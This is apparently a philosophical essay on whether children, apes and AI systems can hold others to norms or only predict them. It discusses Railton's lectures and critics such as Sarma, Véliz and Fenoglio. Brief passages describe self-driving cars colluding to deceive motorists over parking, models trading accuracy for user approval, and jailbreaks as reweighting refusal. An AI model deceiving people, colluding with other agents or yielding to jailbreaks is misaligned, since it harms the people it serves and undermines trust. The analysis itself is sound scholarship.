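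Rakoczy and colleagues counted a protest as normative if the child used normative language, such as "It does not go like this!" They counted imperatives such as "Take the stick!" separately because these might only express what the child wanted to see. Three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when tipping the board was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds did not, but they protested more in that condition when the count included imperatives.

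In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game that used building blocks. Max sometimes said that he would join the game and sometimes said that he would rather build. In both cases he then built something with the blocks, which is what people usually do with them. The children protested much more when he had said that he would join the game.

That rules out the explanation that children simply dislike the action, but perhaps not that they are reacting to a violated prediction. A child who hears Max say "I'm going to dax" has reason to predict daxing and would be surprised if he built instead. The child would not be surprised if he said he was going to build and then did. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines what this method can and cannot reveal about early normative understanding. The children's words count in favour of the normative reading,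 since someone who is merely surprised has no reason to tell Max how the game goes. But children pick up such phrases from adults, and a two-year-old may have the normative thought without the words for it. Silence is also hard to interpret. Children who had corrected Max's mistakes in the warm-up tasks were more likely to protest later, so some of the quiet ones may just have been shy.

Even on the most generous reading, the children were enforcing a rule that Max didn't owe to anyone in particular. This is closer to Hart's criticism of a driver who jumps a red light than to a claim. Their enforcement does show some impartiality. As Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out, a wish to please adults might explain why a child follows a rule, but not why the child objects when somebody else breaks it. The behaviour also occurs outside German daycare centres. *Children across societies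 enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Children across these societies often stepped in when another child seemed to be breaking the rules of a sorting game, though how often and in what style varied.

An experiment on broken commitments comes closer to what one partner owes another. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, 144 three-year-olds agreed in pairs to play a game together. The game then stopped halfway because the partner deliberately abandoned it, because the partner didn't know how to play, or because the apparatus broke. The children presumably predicted none of these, but they protested in normative terms only when the partner quit deliberately. They also became upset at that partner's quitting and later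 told on the partner. They taught the partner who didn't know how to play, and blamed the apparatus when it broke. We would expect someone who accepts excuses to draw these distinctions.

The children's responses could still be strategic, since teaching helps an ignorant partner and protest might bring a defector back. Telling on the partner afterwards is harder to explain this way, unless the child hopes for better behaviour next time. There is also evidence that young children understand what they owe a partner. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) cite a study in which three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task for longer if they had promised an adult to do it. Kachel and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds understand both what they owe a partner and what the partner owes them. If so, people become moral partners, in a small way, by the age of three.

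### Monkeys and apes that refuse food

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) trained capuchin monkeys to exchange a small rock for food. When two monkeys side by side both got cucumber, they nearly always completed the exchange. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to hand over its rock or take the cucumber, and sometimes threw it out of the cage. Refusals were most frequent when the neighbour got the grape without doing anything for it. These results don't establish that the monkeys were demanding equal rewards for equal work, because the main results came from only five females, and the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty compartment. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) note in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* that no grapes were present in the equal condition, so the monkeys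 may have been reacting to the sight of grapes.

In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) tested nine chimpanzees to try to separate the possible explanations. Each chimpanzee took a tool from an apparatus, saw which food it would get, and could then return the tool to collect the food. It was always offered the worse of two foods. A human handed out the food for some chimpanzees, and a machine did for the others. In half of the sessions, another chimpanzee in the next room got the better food, and in the other half that room was empty.

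The chimpanzees refused the food 26.1% of the time with the human and 2.4% of the time with the machine. They refused most when the human served them and no other chimpanzee was present, which is the opposite of what we would expect from envy or a preference for equal rewards. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were disappointed in the human, who could have given them the better food and didn't. In a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology press release, Engelmann says that chimpanzees form special expectations of social partners, and that this is an important step towards a moral sense.

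Engelmann and colleagues describe the reaction as one to "being treated worse than one expected to be treated", but "expected" is ambiguous. The expectation could be normative, meaning that the chimpanzee thought the human *should* have given it the better food, or it could equally be empirical, meaning that zoo chimpanzees are used to humans who bring them nice things and have no such history with machines.

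A refusal might also be a bargaining move, since it can influence a human but not a machine. Engelmann and colleagues think bargaining is unlikely to fully explain the refusals, because the chimpanzees hardly ever begged or threw anything, and in most refusals they simply dropped the tool or took it to a corner. This is reasonable evidence against bargaining, but withdrawing to a corner is also weak evidence of a demand, because a demand is addressed to someone.

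Later results make this less clear. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Animals were not significantly more likely to refuse food because a partner got a better deal. Across all the species, they were more likely to refuse when someone drew their attention to better food. Only two of the studies included a machine, so the data couldn't show whether the animals were disappointed in the human or just in the food. One of the two tested long-tailed macaques, and according to the Leibniz Association's *The evolution of the sense of fairness*, its researchers also attribute the refusals partly to disappointment with the human.

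Radovanović and colleagues repeated the chimpanzee experiment with six bonobos and got a different result. The bonobos refused food most often when a machine served them and a partner got better food. Disappointment in a person can't explain that. The researchers cautiously interpret it as a sign of aversion to unequal treatment, but they can't explain why the bonobos rarely refused food from a human. Only three bonobos faced the machine, so one or two unusual animals could have caused much of the difference.

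An animal's refusal of cucumber can therefore show that it wanted something better, and perhaps that it cares who hands out the food, but not that it thinks anyone owed it a grape. To test for that, one could see whether a chimpanzee stays calm when the human reaches for the better food and drops it by accident, as the three-year-olds stayed calm with an ignorant partner. It would help even more to know whether the chimpanzee ever treats itself as at fault, for example by giving back food that another chimpanzee had earned.

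## Railton's case for cooperation with machines that need no feelings

The three-year-olds who protested when a partner abandoned a game were both upset and critical. Peter Railton, who came up with the example of the money-lending machine, argues that an agent could cooperate on fair terms without getting upset. If he is right, a lack of feelings doesn't prevent machines from cooperating in this way. We would still need to know whether they make demands of others or only predict what others will do.

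### What a social contract requires of an agent

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes an agent that can

- foresee and evaluate where its actions lead
- assess benefits and harms to itself and to others
- make commitments
- regulate its own behaviour accordingly.

People and such an agent could negotiate terms that both would hold themselves to. Railton calls this something like social-contract reasoning. Humans find it easier to live by norms because they feel loyalty and guilt and can forgive one another, but he doesn't think doing so requires these feelings.

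He compares this with translation. A program can render the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "snows of previous years", without feeling any nostalgia. A machine could likewise use someone's behavior to work out what they want, and give that some weight in its decisions, without sharing the feeling. In the interview with Devolder, Railton says this is enough for concern, which need not involve "a warm heart".

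Railton's precedent is institutions such as universities, governments and companies, which have goals of their own, make commitments and check that others keep theirs, all without feeling guilt. But institutions act through people, who can feel guilt. The precedent supports the claim that a party to an agreement can lack feelings, but it is much weaker evidence that norms would survive in a community where nobody had any.

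### Cooperating first

Railton's account of the origins of cooperation begins with infants. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes and ears until she had proof that they worked would never learn anything, because she would need them to get the proof. She has to trust them first and adjust when they mislead her, and she has to treat the people around her the same way. Railton calls this trust "default" because it comes before any evidence, and "defeasible" because bad experiences can end it.

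According to the University of Oxford's *2022 Lectures*, a web page about Railton's Uehiro Lectures, nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program into machines, so he asks whether they could learn ethics instead. In the second lecture, Railton suggests that they would need to start with a few social motives:

- a readiness to cooperate with strangers by default
- indirect reciprocity, which means helping members of a group without expecting the same individuals to return the help (hunter-gatherers share food like this without keeping exact accounts)
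- some concern for how others fare, and for how others see one.

Concern for others can't do the job alone, as a Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the victim with 0. An agent values its own payoff plus *w* times the other's payoff, so *w* is the weight it gives to the other's goals. The agent then values the outcomes as follows:

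| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If *w* is 0.5, the agent does better by cheating a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and by cooperating with a cheat (2.5 against 1.5), which is the opposite of reciprocity. If *w* is above two thirds, the agent cooperates with everyone, even someone who has cheated it a hundred times.

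Railton says that something similar happened with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were at first so accommodating that drivers in California learned to jump in ahead of them at intersections. The cars had to become more assertive. An agent therefore needs a disposition to stop cooperating with those who exploit it, as well as some concern for them. But neither requires the agent to think that the other party has broken an agreement. The agent gives the other's payoff the same weight *w* whether the other party earned it or stole it.

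### Hobbes's laws for any agent

In the last of the lectures, Railton (2022) contrasts "reasonable" agents with merely rational, self-interested ones. Suppose two self-interested cars know that they will meet on exactly 100 mornings. Each will defect on the last morning, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. That leaves nothing to protect on the 99th morning either, and the same reasoning takes them back to the first. Railton thinks that reasonable agents would avoid this, and he finds the method in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651):

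1. A cooperates first, with no guarantee that B will do the same.
2. This was a risk for A, so B can take it as a credible sign that A wants to cooperate.
3. Hobbes says that anyone who receives a free gift should give the giver no reason to regret it, so B cooperates in the next round.
4. A can foresee this and carries on cooperating.
5. If B defects at first but later regrets it, A pardons B and tries again.

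Hobbes called principles of this kind laws of nature. In the second lecture, Railton reads several aloud, replacing "man" with "agent". An agent should seek peace as far as it has hope of getting it, which Railton interprets as default cooperation. It should want no more liberty against others than it would allow them against itself, and it should accommodate itself to others. When it punishes, it should consider the good that may follow, not the size of the past evil. It should treat others as equals and not act as judge in its own case.

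Hobbes himself warned that where no power can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy. Railton replies to a related objection, that Hobbes relied on a sovereign to enforce cooperation, by saying that people must already have cooperated without security to create a sovereign. He may be right about how governments begin, but this doesn't make going first any safer.

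Going first also doesn't prove that an agent is reasonable in Railton's sense. Suppose B will defect in the first round but might cooperate in the ten rounds after that if A goes first. A loses 1 by cooperating first, and gains 2 more from each later round of mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. If the chance that B responds is above one in twenty, A gains on average, so even a purely selfish agent would go first. A reasonable agent acts differently from a selfish one only when there is nothing more to gain, for example when a car gives way on the last morning to a car it will never meet again.

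Railton's list leaves out Hobbes's third law, that people should perform the covenants they have made. Hobbes defines injustice as failing to do this. Someone who gives a free gift hopes for a return but has no right to one, so a recipient who gives nothing back is ungrateful but not unjust. The laws that Railton reads out explain well how agents could start cooperating and resume after a lapse, but only the third law gives the other party a claim. Railton could easily add it, since the 2020 chapter already includes the ability to make commitments.

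### Cars that wait, merge and collude

In one of Railton's examples, two self-driving cars arrive together at a Y-junction where neither has priority. He thinks self-interested cars would sit there all day because neither would let the other go first. That is probably too pessimistic, since under the junction payoffs used earlier, going second is better than not going at all. The cars would still need a way to settle the order, and one could do this by signalling that it will wait.

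The other car's expectation is at first only a prediction about what the signal means. If the signalling car then pulls out anyway, its behaviour is more than unexpected, because it encouraged the other car to rely on it. The return favour is different because the car that waits today may have a different car wait for it tomorrow, one that never received anything from it and owes it nothing in particular. Drivers could criticise anyone who never gives way, but a car could take part in the practice just by forecasting how often others give way.

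A similar question arises when a driver on the motorway leaves a gap in front of a car that is trying to join. The driver may have slowed down to let the car in, or may just be slow to speed up. Railton describes systems that infer another driver's goal from how they move. The systems use this goal to estimate what the driver will do next, but the estimate is still a prediction, however accurate it is.

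In the interview, Railton considers a human driver who fakes a move to make a self-driving car hold back, and then squeezes in. He thinks people have an obligation not to do this, much like the obligation to be honest with one another. If everyone did it, the cars would learn to block people pre-emptively, and drivers and cars would go back to obstructing each other. That is a good reason not to deceive the cars. But a car that learns to block has only changed its forecast of what people will do, so any demand for honesty here comes from Railton and other road users.

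The queue-jumper is a better candidate for a demand. Roadworks have closed a lane, most drivers have moved over early, and one driver speeds down the empty lane and tries to push in at the front. The others close their gaps, and Railton says self-driving cars must be able to do the same. The human drivers are responding to what they see as a breach. A car that closed the gap only to avoid losing a place would also shut out a driver who had broken down and was trying to rejoin the queue.

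The local rule determines whether there is a breach. Where drivers are supposed to use both lanes and merge in turn at the closure, the driver in the empty lane has done nothing wrong, and anyone who closes the gap is at fault. The movements are the same under either rule, so a car can tell whether there is a breach only if it represents what drivers are supposed to do there.

The third lecture puts a self-driving car in the queue-jumper's position. The car tries to push in, the other driver resists, and the car has to work out why this failed and whether to try a different strategy next time. The car may give up jumping queues because it has learned that this fails. If it starts again in a town with more timid drivers, it has learned how drivers react without accepting queuing as a norm.

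Railton also imagines Teslas that conspire over parking by telling each other about free spaces and using decoy behaviour to mislead other motorists. All of his mechanisms could work perfectly among the Teslas. Each could give weight to the others' goals, return favours and stop helping any Tesla that kept spaces to itself. They might even hold each other to the scheme, as thieves can. The other motorists have a complaint because the cars deceive them, and they would have it even if they had expected the deception.

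Railton says that this kind of collusion would reduce public trust and lead to regulation. That gives the Teslas only a self-interested reason not to collude. He gives a better answer earlier in the lecture, when he says that moral considerations cannot be parochial or depend on authority and sanctions. By that standard, a Tesla that gave up the decoys only because it expected a ban would not be responding to the moral reason against them.

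Reputation supports cooperation in most of these cases. Self-driving cars could share ratings of drivers, passengers and each other, and report any vehicle whose rating didn't match its behaviour. A rating can be a pure forecast, like an insurance premium. Railton wants people with bad ratings to be able to earn their way back, and says this raises issues of justice, which go beyond whether the ratings are accurate. Someone who has twice been sick in a taxi because of an illness may well be sick again, and can accept that forecast but still object to being treated like a drunk.

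### Human drivers and automated cars

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue in *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2020) that people and automated cars form expectations in different ways, which could cause crashes when they share the road. For example, a driver who is used to human drivers may assume that the car in front will go through an amber light, and run into the back of a more cautious automated car. That driver has made a wrong prediction, but Nyholm and Smids also discuss the normative question of who should adapt. They think we should consider making human driving more like automated driving, for instance through technology in people's cars, as well as the reverse.

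The 2025 "Drivership" proposal applies Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations to automated driving. The two can easily conflict. On a road where most people drive slightly above the speed limit, an automated car that keeps to the limit may surprise the driver behind it, even though that driver believes people approve of keeping to the limit. An engineer has to take both into account. But in Drivership these are people's expectations about the car, and the car could satisfy all of them without having expectations of its own.

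### What a borrower owes a machine

The lending machine is the only one of these cases that involves an explicit promise. Railton gives two reasons to think the borrower is obliged to repay. One is that a contract specifies when the money is due and the penalty if it isn't paid, which he calls "part of what we mean by obligation". The other is that it would be unfair not to reciprocate when the machine has dealt honestly. Railton doesn't see what the borrower's inner experiences have to do with the obligation.

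The first reason is close to the view of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you don't. On that view, a borrower who defaults and pays the penalty has done everything the contract required. This may be sensible for library fines, but most people would say that a borrower who plans from the start to default has cheated the lender, even if the penalty covers the loss. So Railton's case has to depend mainly on the second reason.

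The machine may predict repayment, but the promise also makes repayment something the borrower owes. As with the known liar, the borrower would still owe the money even if they were unlikely to repay it. But the machine might not be the one entitled to demand it. If the borrower loses their job and asks for the debt to be cancelled, someone must have the authority to agree. If only the machine's owner has that authority, the machine is more like a debt collector, and the borrower owes the money to the owner.

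If the machine can cancel the debt itself, it has one of the powers of a creditor, but that isn't enough to hold the borrower to the promise. A machine could cancel debts whenever collecting them cost more than they were worth, and pursue the rest because they were worth more than the cost of collection. To hold the borrower to the promise, its reason for objecting to nonpayment would have to be that the borrower *promised* to pay.

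### Interests, trust and accountability

Kiener thinks Hobbes might well have welcomed machines into the social contract, since Hobbes defined reason as a kind of calculation. But Kiener also argues that the parties to a social contract have interests, benefit from cooperation, trust one another and hold one another accountable, and that none of this applies to AI systems in the way it applies to people.

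At the lectures, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that satisfying an interest makes someone's life go better, and that AI systems have no well-being to improve. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones but maintained that they are still genuine, because events can advance or set back a system's objectives.

His example in the third lecture is a college that owns shares in oil companies. Everyone on the governing board may personally want to sell them, but the board has to consider the *college's* interest, and someone could take its head to court for ignoring that interest. So people recognise interests that belong to something without consciousness.

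McMahan could answer that the college's interests matter because of the students and scholars it serves. Railton's definition also covers a chess program, which has the objective of winning, yet nobody wrongs the program by beating it. Such interests are enough for game theory, because they help to predict what a system will do, but they don't explain why anyone should care whether it succeeds. Railton can avoid part of this problem in the lending case, where the claim comes from a promise. But he would then need to show that a promise to something without well-being can be binding, and McMahan would presumably question that too.

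Kiener also questions whether people can trust AI systems or only rely on them. People normally reserve trust for full moral agents, and Railton repeatedly says that AI systems are not moral agents. He calls them "allies", which are more than tools but less than persons. Kiener concludes that Railton is using a more limited notion of trust than the one in social contract theory.

Railton's classroom polls provide some indirect evidence about how people see such machines. In the 2020 chapter, he reports asking students about a roommate who pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. Typically 70% to 80% said they would trust the roommate less. He also asked about programming self-driving cars to hit a wall and kill their own passenger if this would save five pedestrians. Approval rose from 35% to 65% over several years. Railton suggests that students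 had stopped thinking of the cars as agents with a character and begun to think about general rules. The polls were informal, as he acknowledges, but they fit Kiener's view, because the students seem to have been asking what rule the cars should follow rather than whether they could trust a car as they would trust a roommate.

Accountability is the most serious of Kiener's objections, because a contract gives each party the standing to call the other to account. Railton concedes a great deal by agreeing that AI systems are not yet accountable, to people or to each other, in any morally relevant sense. His agents might keep every agreement they make, but without accountability, the other party would have nobody to complain to if they broke one.

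### Norms and penalties for AI agents

In 2022, Railton thought that machines had no capacity for practical reasoning and would not get one soon. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) write that most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning and memory. They still find little reason to think that these agents have conscious experiences.

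Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities. One is expectation, by which they mean assigning expected values to the available actions. Another is learning, which involves revising expectations when the outcome doesn't match them. Both concern empirical expectations, which Luhmann calls cognitive. Chai and Railton list the ability to regulate oneself by norms separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. So an agent could have all seven basic capacities without having normative expectations of anyone.

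Chai and Railton think AI agents will need norms for essentially the same reasons as humans. An agent with goals needs freedom, security and resources, and is worse off in a society full of coercion and deception. Agents could learn principles against unilateral harm, deception and breaking agreements, and apply them to their own conduct and that of others. Chai and Railton also cite experiments in which artificial agents learned to cooperate without programmed social norms.

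An agent that applied such a principle to others would come closer to holding them to a standard than anything in the driving examples. But Chai and Railton argue for adopting norms on the grounds that agents do better with them. That gives a selfish agent a reason to want *others* to keep their agreements, but only sometimes a reason to keep its own.

On accountability, Chai and Railton again point to institutions. Courts and regulators can fine a company, withdraw its licence or break it up, and none of this requires the company to feel remorse. They say that, for now, responsibility for what an AI agent does seems to lie with its producer or user. As agents become more autonomous, there may be accidents for which neither is at fault. In such cases, they suggest limiting the agent's resources or freedom of action, which would work as punishment does in learning.

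This would make AI agents answerable in one sense, because misconduct would have consequences for them, but it is less clear that they would answer for what they did. An agent that loses access to its funds after breaking a contract may learn to avoid breaches that are likely to be detected, whereas a person who accepts a penalty as fair also has a reason to avoid breaches that nobody will detect. The proposal also deals more with how people could hold machines to account than with how a machine could hold a person to account.

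Chai and Railton acknowledge that it may be hard even to identify the agent, because several agents can work within one process and developers continually update or replace them. This difficulty affects claims as well as penalties. If a developer replaces the lending machine with a new version the day after the loan, the borrower may reasonably ask whether the new version can collect or forgive the debt. Similar questions arise when companies merge, but companies have registers and company law to settle them.

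The working paper is also more cautious about motives than the lectures. In 2022 Railton saw no reason why developers couldn't build machines with the social motives he finds in infants. Chai and Railton now stress that evolution favoured such motives in humans, while AI agents have no comparable history. They think that creating many capable agents without these motives poses a problem of unknown size.

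The balance of power makes this more pressing. Railton said in the second lecture that Hobbes's laws apply among agents of roughly equal power. Chai and Railton ask whether people can expect AI agents to treat them better than they treat AI agents. If such agents cooperate only because it benefits them, the terms will depend on what people can still offer or threaten. If the agents could recognise a claim, a person with nothing left to offer could still appeal to a promise the agents had made.

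## Arguments that machines could have only statistical expectations

Several philosophers deny that a machine could recognise a promise as binding or hold anyone else to one. On their view, a machine may predict what people will do, and even what they will object to, but it has no objections of its own. Most of these philosophers write about whether machines can be responsible for their actions, so that people could properly blame them. Holding others accountable differs from being accountable, but many of the same arguments apply to both, and a moral partner must be capable of both.

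### Resentment needs feeling

The simplest argument starts from the emotions that Strawson and Wallace discuss:

1. To hold someone to a standard is to be liable to resentment, indignation or guilt if they breach it.
2. These attitudes consist partly of emotions.
3. Machines have no emotions.
4. So machines hold nobody to a standard.

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, accept the second premise. They think a full member of the moral community must be able to have reactive attitudes, recognize other people's reactive attitudes as demands, and respond to those demands. A "weak" AI, as they use the term, may behave exactly like a person but has no inner life. If someone insults it and it replies "How could you say that to me?", it only seems to be demanding better treatment. Blaming it would be like blaming a coffee table for a bruised knee. Weak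 AIs wouldn't become members of the moral community even if they were common. Smith and Vickers point out that we wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder even if more than half the people in the world were three or younger.

But they don't accept the third premise for all machines. A "strong" AI does have an inner life, and one with the right emotional capacities would differ from us only in being artificial, which they consider morally irrelevant. They admit that nobody can directly observe whether a machine has an inner life, but the same is true of other people.

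Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains why feeling might matter. A moral zombie gives to charity and apologises for its mistakes just as a person would, but feels nothing. If it were standing on a woman's foot and moved when she said it hurt, Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Its values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one counts. Véliz concludes that beings that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. If so, they presumably can't object for moral reasons either.

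One reply is that something else could do the work of resentment. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that companies can have reactive attitudes without being conscious. Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, summarises their account of guilt. A guilty company believes that it is responsible for a wrong, concentrates on its own failure, submits to criticism, compensates people, and changes whatever led to the wrong. Indignation could work in a similar way. A clothing company that learns that a supplier has been locking workers in a factory might demand an explanation, keep the matter on its board's agenda, and refuse to drop the complaint in return for a discount. (The people on the board can feel indignant, of course, so this example has the same weakness as Railton's comparison with institutions.)

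Semler accepts that companies and machines could have guilt in this functional sense, but thinks this leaves out the feeling of guilt. After an oil spill, people can make the company pay and improve its safety procedures, but they also want someone to feel bad. The feeling seems to matter more for guilt than for resentment. Victims often want the person who hurt them to feel remorse, whereas few wrongdoers insist that their victims be angry. A wrongdoer can apologise and make amends to someone who complains calmly.

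Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of attitudes such as love, and therefore moral patients, even if they aren't conscious. But parents love newborns, who don't hold anyone to expectations, so a machine could also be a fitting object of such attitudes without having any itself.

Semler, whose thesis Véliz co-supervised, also replies to Véliz that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. For example, someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Semler takes moral understanding to be a grasp of how moral claims relate to the reasons for them, and thinks we can test it much as a teacher tests a student, by asking for explanations and posing new cases. A zombie might pass this test, explaining for instance that staying on the woman's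 foot after she has complained is worse than stepping on it by accident.

Véliz can reply that the people in such examples have all felt something. Véliz requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain, so the refugee example doesn't settle whether a being that had never felt anything could understand what is bad about a sore foot. But the argument is much weaker for promises than for injuries, because not every demand is about pain. To hold a borrower to a debt, a lender mainly has to understand that the borrower gave their word and that the lender handed over the money because of it.

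Véliz also gives two answers to the objection that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one. The first is that programmers can only give a machine substitutes for moral reasons, such as an instruction not to make people cry, which fails when a child needs a vaccination. That was a fair criticism of hand-written rules, but language models now handle such exceptions easily, though they may just be using better substitutes. The second is that treating machines as moral agents may let the people who build and deploy them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about what machines can understand.

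The second half of Wallace's definition does not require feeling either. A machine might believe that resentment would be appropriate, provided someone can explain that belief without circularity.

### A score can't bind

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets aside the question of what machines feel and argues from how they work:

1. An agent bound by a norm won't trade it for other advantages, however large, and can stop when it is about to break it.
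2. An optimising system converts everything it cares about into a single score and always does whatever scores highest.
3. Such a system will therefore break any norm if it gains enough elsewhere, and it never stops but only moves on to the next-best option.
4. So no optimising system can be bound by a norm.

If this is right, an optimising system can't recognise anyone's claim on it, and when someone else breaks an agreement, it registers only a worse outcome.

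Sarma's argument is mainly about language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a score, and further training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. Sarma gives the example of a system for which accuracy is worth 100 points, and which will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. According to Sarma, "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do something it normally refuses to do, work in the same way, by changing the situation so that complying scores higher than refusing.

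Whether the system will lie depends on how much pleasing the user can add to its score. Suppose a true answer adds 100 points and pleasing the user can never add more than 50. The system will then never give an answer it is certain is false, but it will still risk giving a false one. An answer with a 40% chance of being false loses 40 points on average, so the system will give it if pleasing the user adds 50. If truth adds 5,000 points instead, the system will accept only risks below 1%. People also take small risks of saying something false whenever they answer from memory. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference and not a norm, and the score does indeed contain no rule that forbids lying. But having a single score doesn't by itself mean that a system will lie whenever lying would please the user.

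The first premise also seems too strict for people. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house will break that promise if they have to take an injured child to hospital, but nobody would conclude that the promise never bound them. Their later call to explain, apologise and offer to come on Sunday shows that it did. A norm can give way to something more important and still leave an obligation to make amends. Car A has no such obligation once it has found the option with the highest expected payoff.

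Sarma's second requirement, the ability to stop, has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. Sarma compares it to pulling one's hand away from a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its software hangs. Neither involves recognising a norm. Sarma thinks a real agent must meet both requirements together, with the stop built into the agent and triggered by the norm itself. But this doesn't explain how anything detects that it is about to do something impermissible, as opposed to dangerous or disadvantageous.

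One could object that people optimise too, for money, status or, in a sense, the spread of their genes. Sarma replies that optimisation doesn't determine everything people do. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but the minds it produced don't simply pursue reproduction, which is why people use contraception. An executive who pursues higher earnings can still refuse to cross a moral line, and violates a norm if they cross it.

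This is a good reply, but it also applies to language models. Training selects a model's internal settings by their score, much as evolution selected brains by their effects on reproduction. When the finished model answers a question, it normally doesn't use the reward model. It calculates how probable each next piece of text is, and a program picks one. The most probable text need not be the text that would have earned the highest reward, and training might have produced many different mechanisms for calculating those probabilities. Sarma confuses how developers trained the system with how it decides, by treating the choice of the most probable text as the same kind of maximising that went on in training. One could equally say that a person always utters whichever sentence their brain made most likely, but that wouldn't show whether they regard lying as forbidden.

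We would have to investigate whether a trained model contains anything that works like a binding norm. Jailbreaks suggest that many refusals are fragile, though people can also be talked into things they would normally refuse to do. Sarma counts a person's lapse as a failure to use a capacity they have, but a machine's lapse as a sign that it has no such capacity. Sarma even holds that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity but never that it has it, which would mean they could never establish that a person has it either.

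Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, suggests that agents can be committed to norms they sometimes break, so long as they are ready to criticise themselves, accept criticism and try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs about right and wrong directly from a model's internal workings, and proposes a behavioural test instead. When a committed system's own limits change, it changes how it thinks about the problem so that it keeps pursuing its aim as well as it can. Suppose a delivery robot has agreed to arrive by noon and its battery begins to fail. If it plans a shorter route with cruder calculations and drops less important errands, that is evidence of commitment.

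This account reverses Sarma's argument by treating good optimisation as the sign of a commitment. But the robot would pass the same test if it were delivering stolen goods to meet a sales target. The test measures how firmly a system holds an aim, not whether it thinks it owes the delivery to the customer.

### Demands need standing

If a spectator at a cricket match shouts "Out!", they may be right, but only the umpire's decision sends the batter off. Perhaps a machine that complains about a broken promise is like the spectator:

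1. To make a demand of someone is to treat them as having a commitment and oneself as entitled to hold them to it.
2. Commitments and entitlements exist only in a social practice whose members keep track of what each of them owes and answer to one another for it.
3. Machines have no place in such a practice.
4. So a machine can produce the words of a demand, but it can't make one.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes the second premise from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who calls this tracking of commitments *scorekeeping*. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. People decide whether an answer is correct, people bear the consequences of acting on it, and an answer that nobody reads has no standing. If a chatbot writes "You promised to send the file", the sentence becomes a reproach only when a person takes it as one. A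 better model would be more persuasive, but it would be in the same position. Fenoglio therefore denies that any test of behaviour could show that a machine has standing.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant machines standing, and rules out only that a machine could acquire it by its own efforts. The law already grants standing quite freely. Companies can sue, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two guardians to speak for it. A parliament could likewise allow an AI agent to own money and take a borrower to court. But the river doesn't hold anyone to an obligation, so granting legal standing isn't enough to produce normative expectations.

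Refusing someone standing doesn't remove it either. Before the American Civil War, courts generally wouldn't enforce a promise made to an enslaved person. If a community creates standing by granting it, a slave-owner who broke such a promise owed the enslaved person nothing, and the abolitionists were mistaken. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people took part in scorekeeping, since they made promises, gave reasons and protested, whether or not their owners acknowledged it. That seems right, but it means that standing depends at least partly on what someone can do, and machines might learn to do the same things.

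Elizabeth Cargile Williams takes roughly this view in *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Williams describes being angry at supermarket checkout machines and feeling manipulated by LinkedIn's notifications, but suggests that participant attitudes fit only when both sides can reason together and can contest and shape the norms that bind them. In Williams's view, the machines of 2023 couldn't do this, so they deserved a third stance between the participant and objective stances. Under this criterion, unlike Fenoglio's, better reasoning could affect whether participant attitudes fit a machine.

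In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) thinks that membership in the moral community requires even less. Gogoshin imagines someone who promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch a match. The friend's resentment stings, so next time the person may help only to avoid being resented. That will satisfy the friend, because people can't observe each other's reasons directly. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise train people to behave well and don't require them to act for moral reasons. A robot that reliably followed the relevant moral rules would therefore meet the standard for responsibility that people actually apply to one another. A higher standard would exclude many people who are already members.

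Gogoshin may underestimate how much people care about motives, since friends mind if someone helps them only to avoid a row. But even if Gogoshin is right, this only means that others can make demands of the robot. It might still follow every rule for years and never object when someone else broke one.

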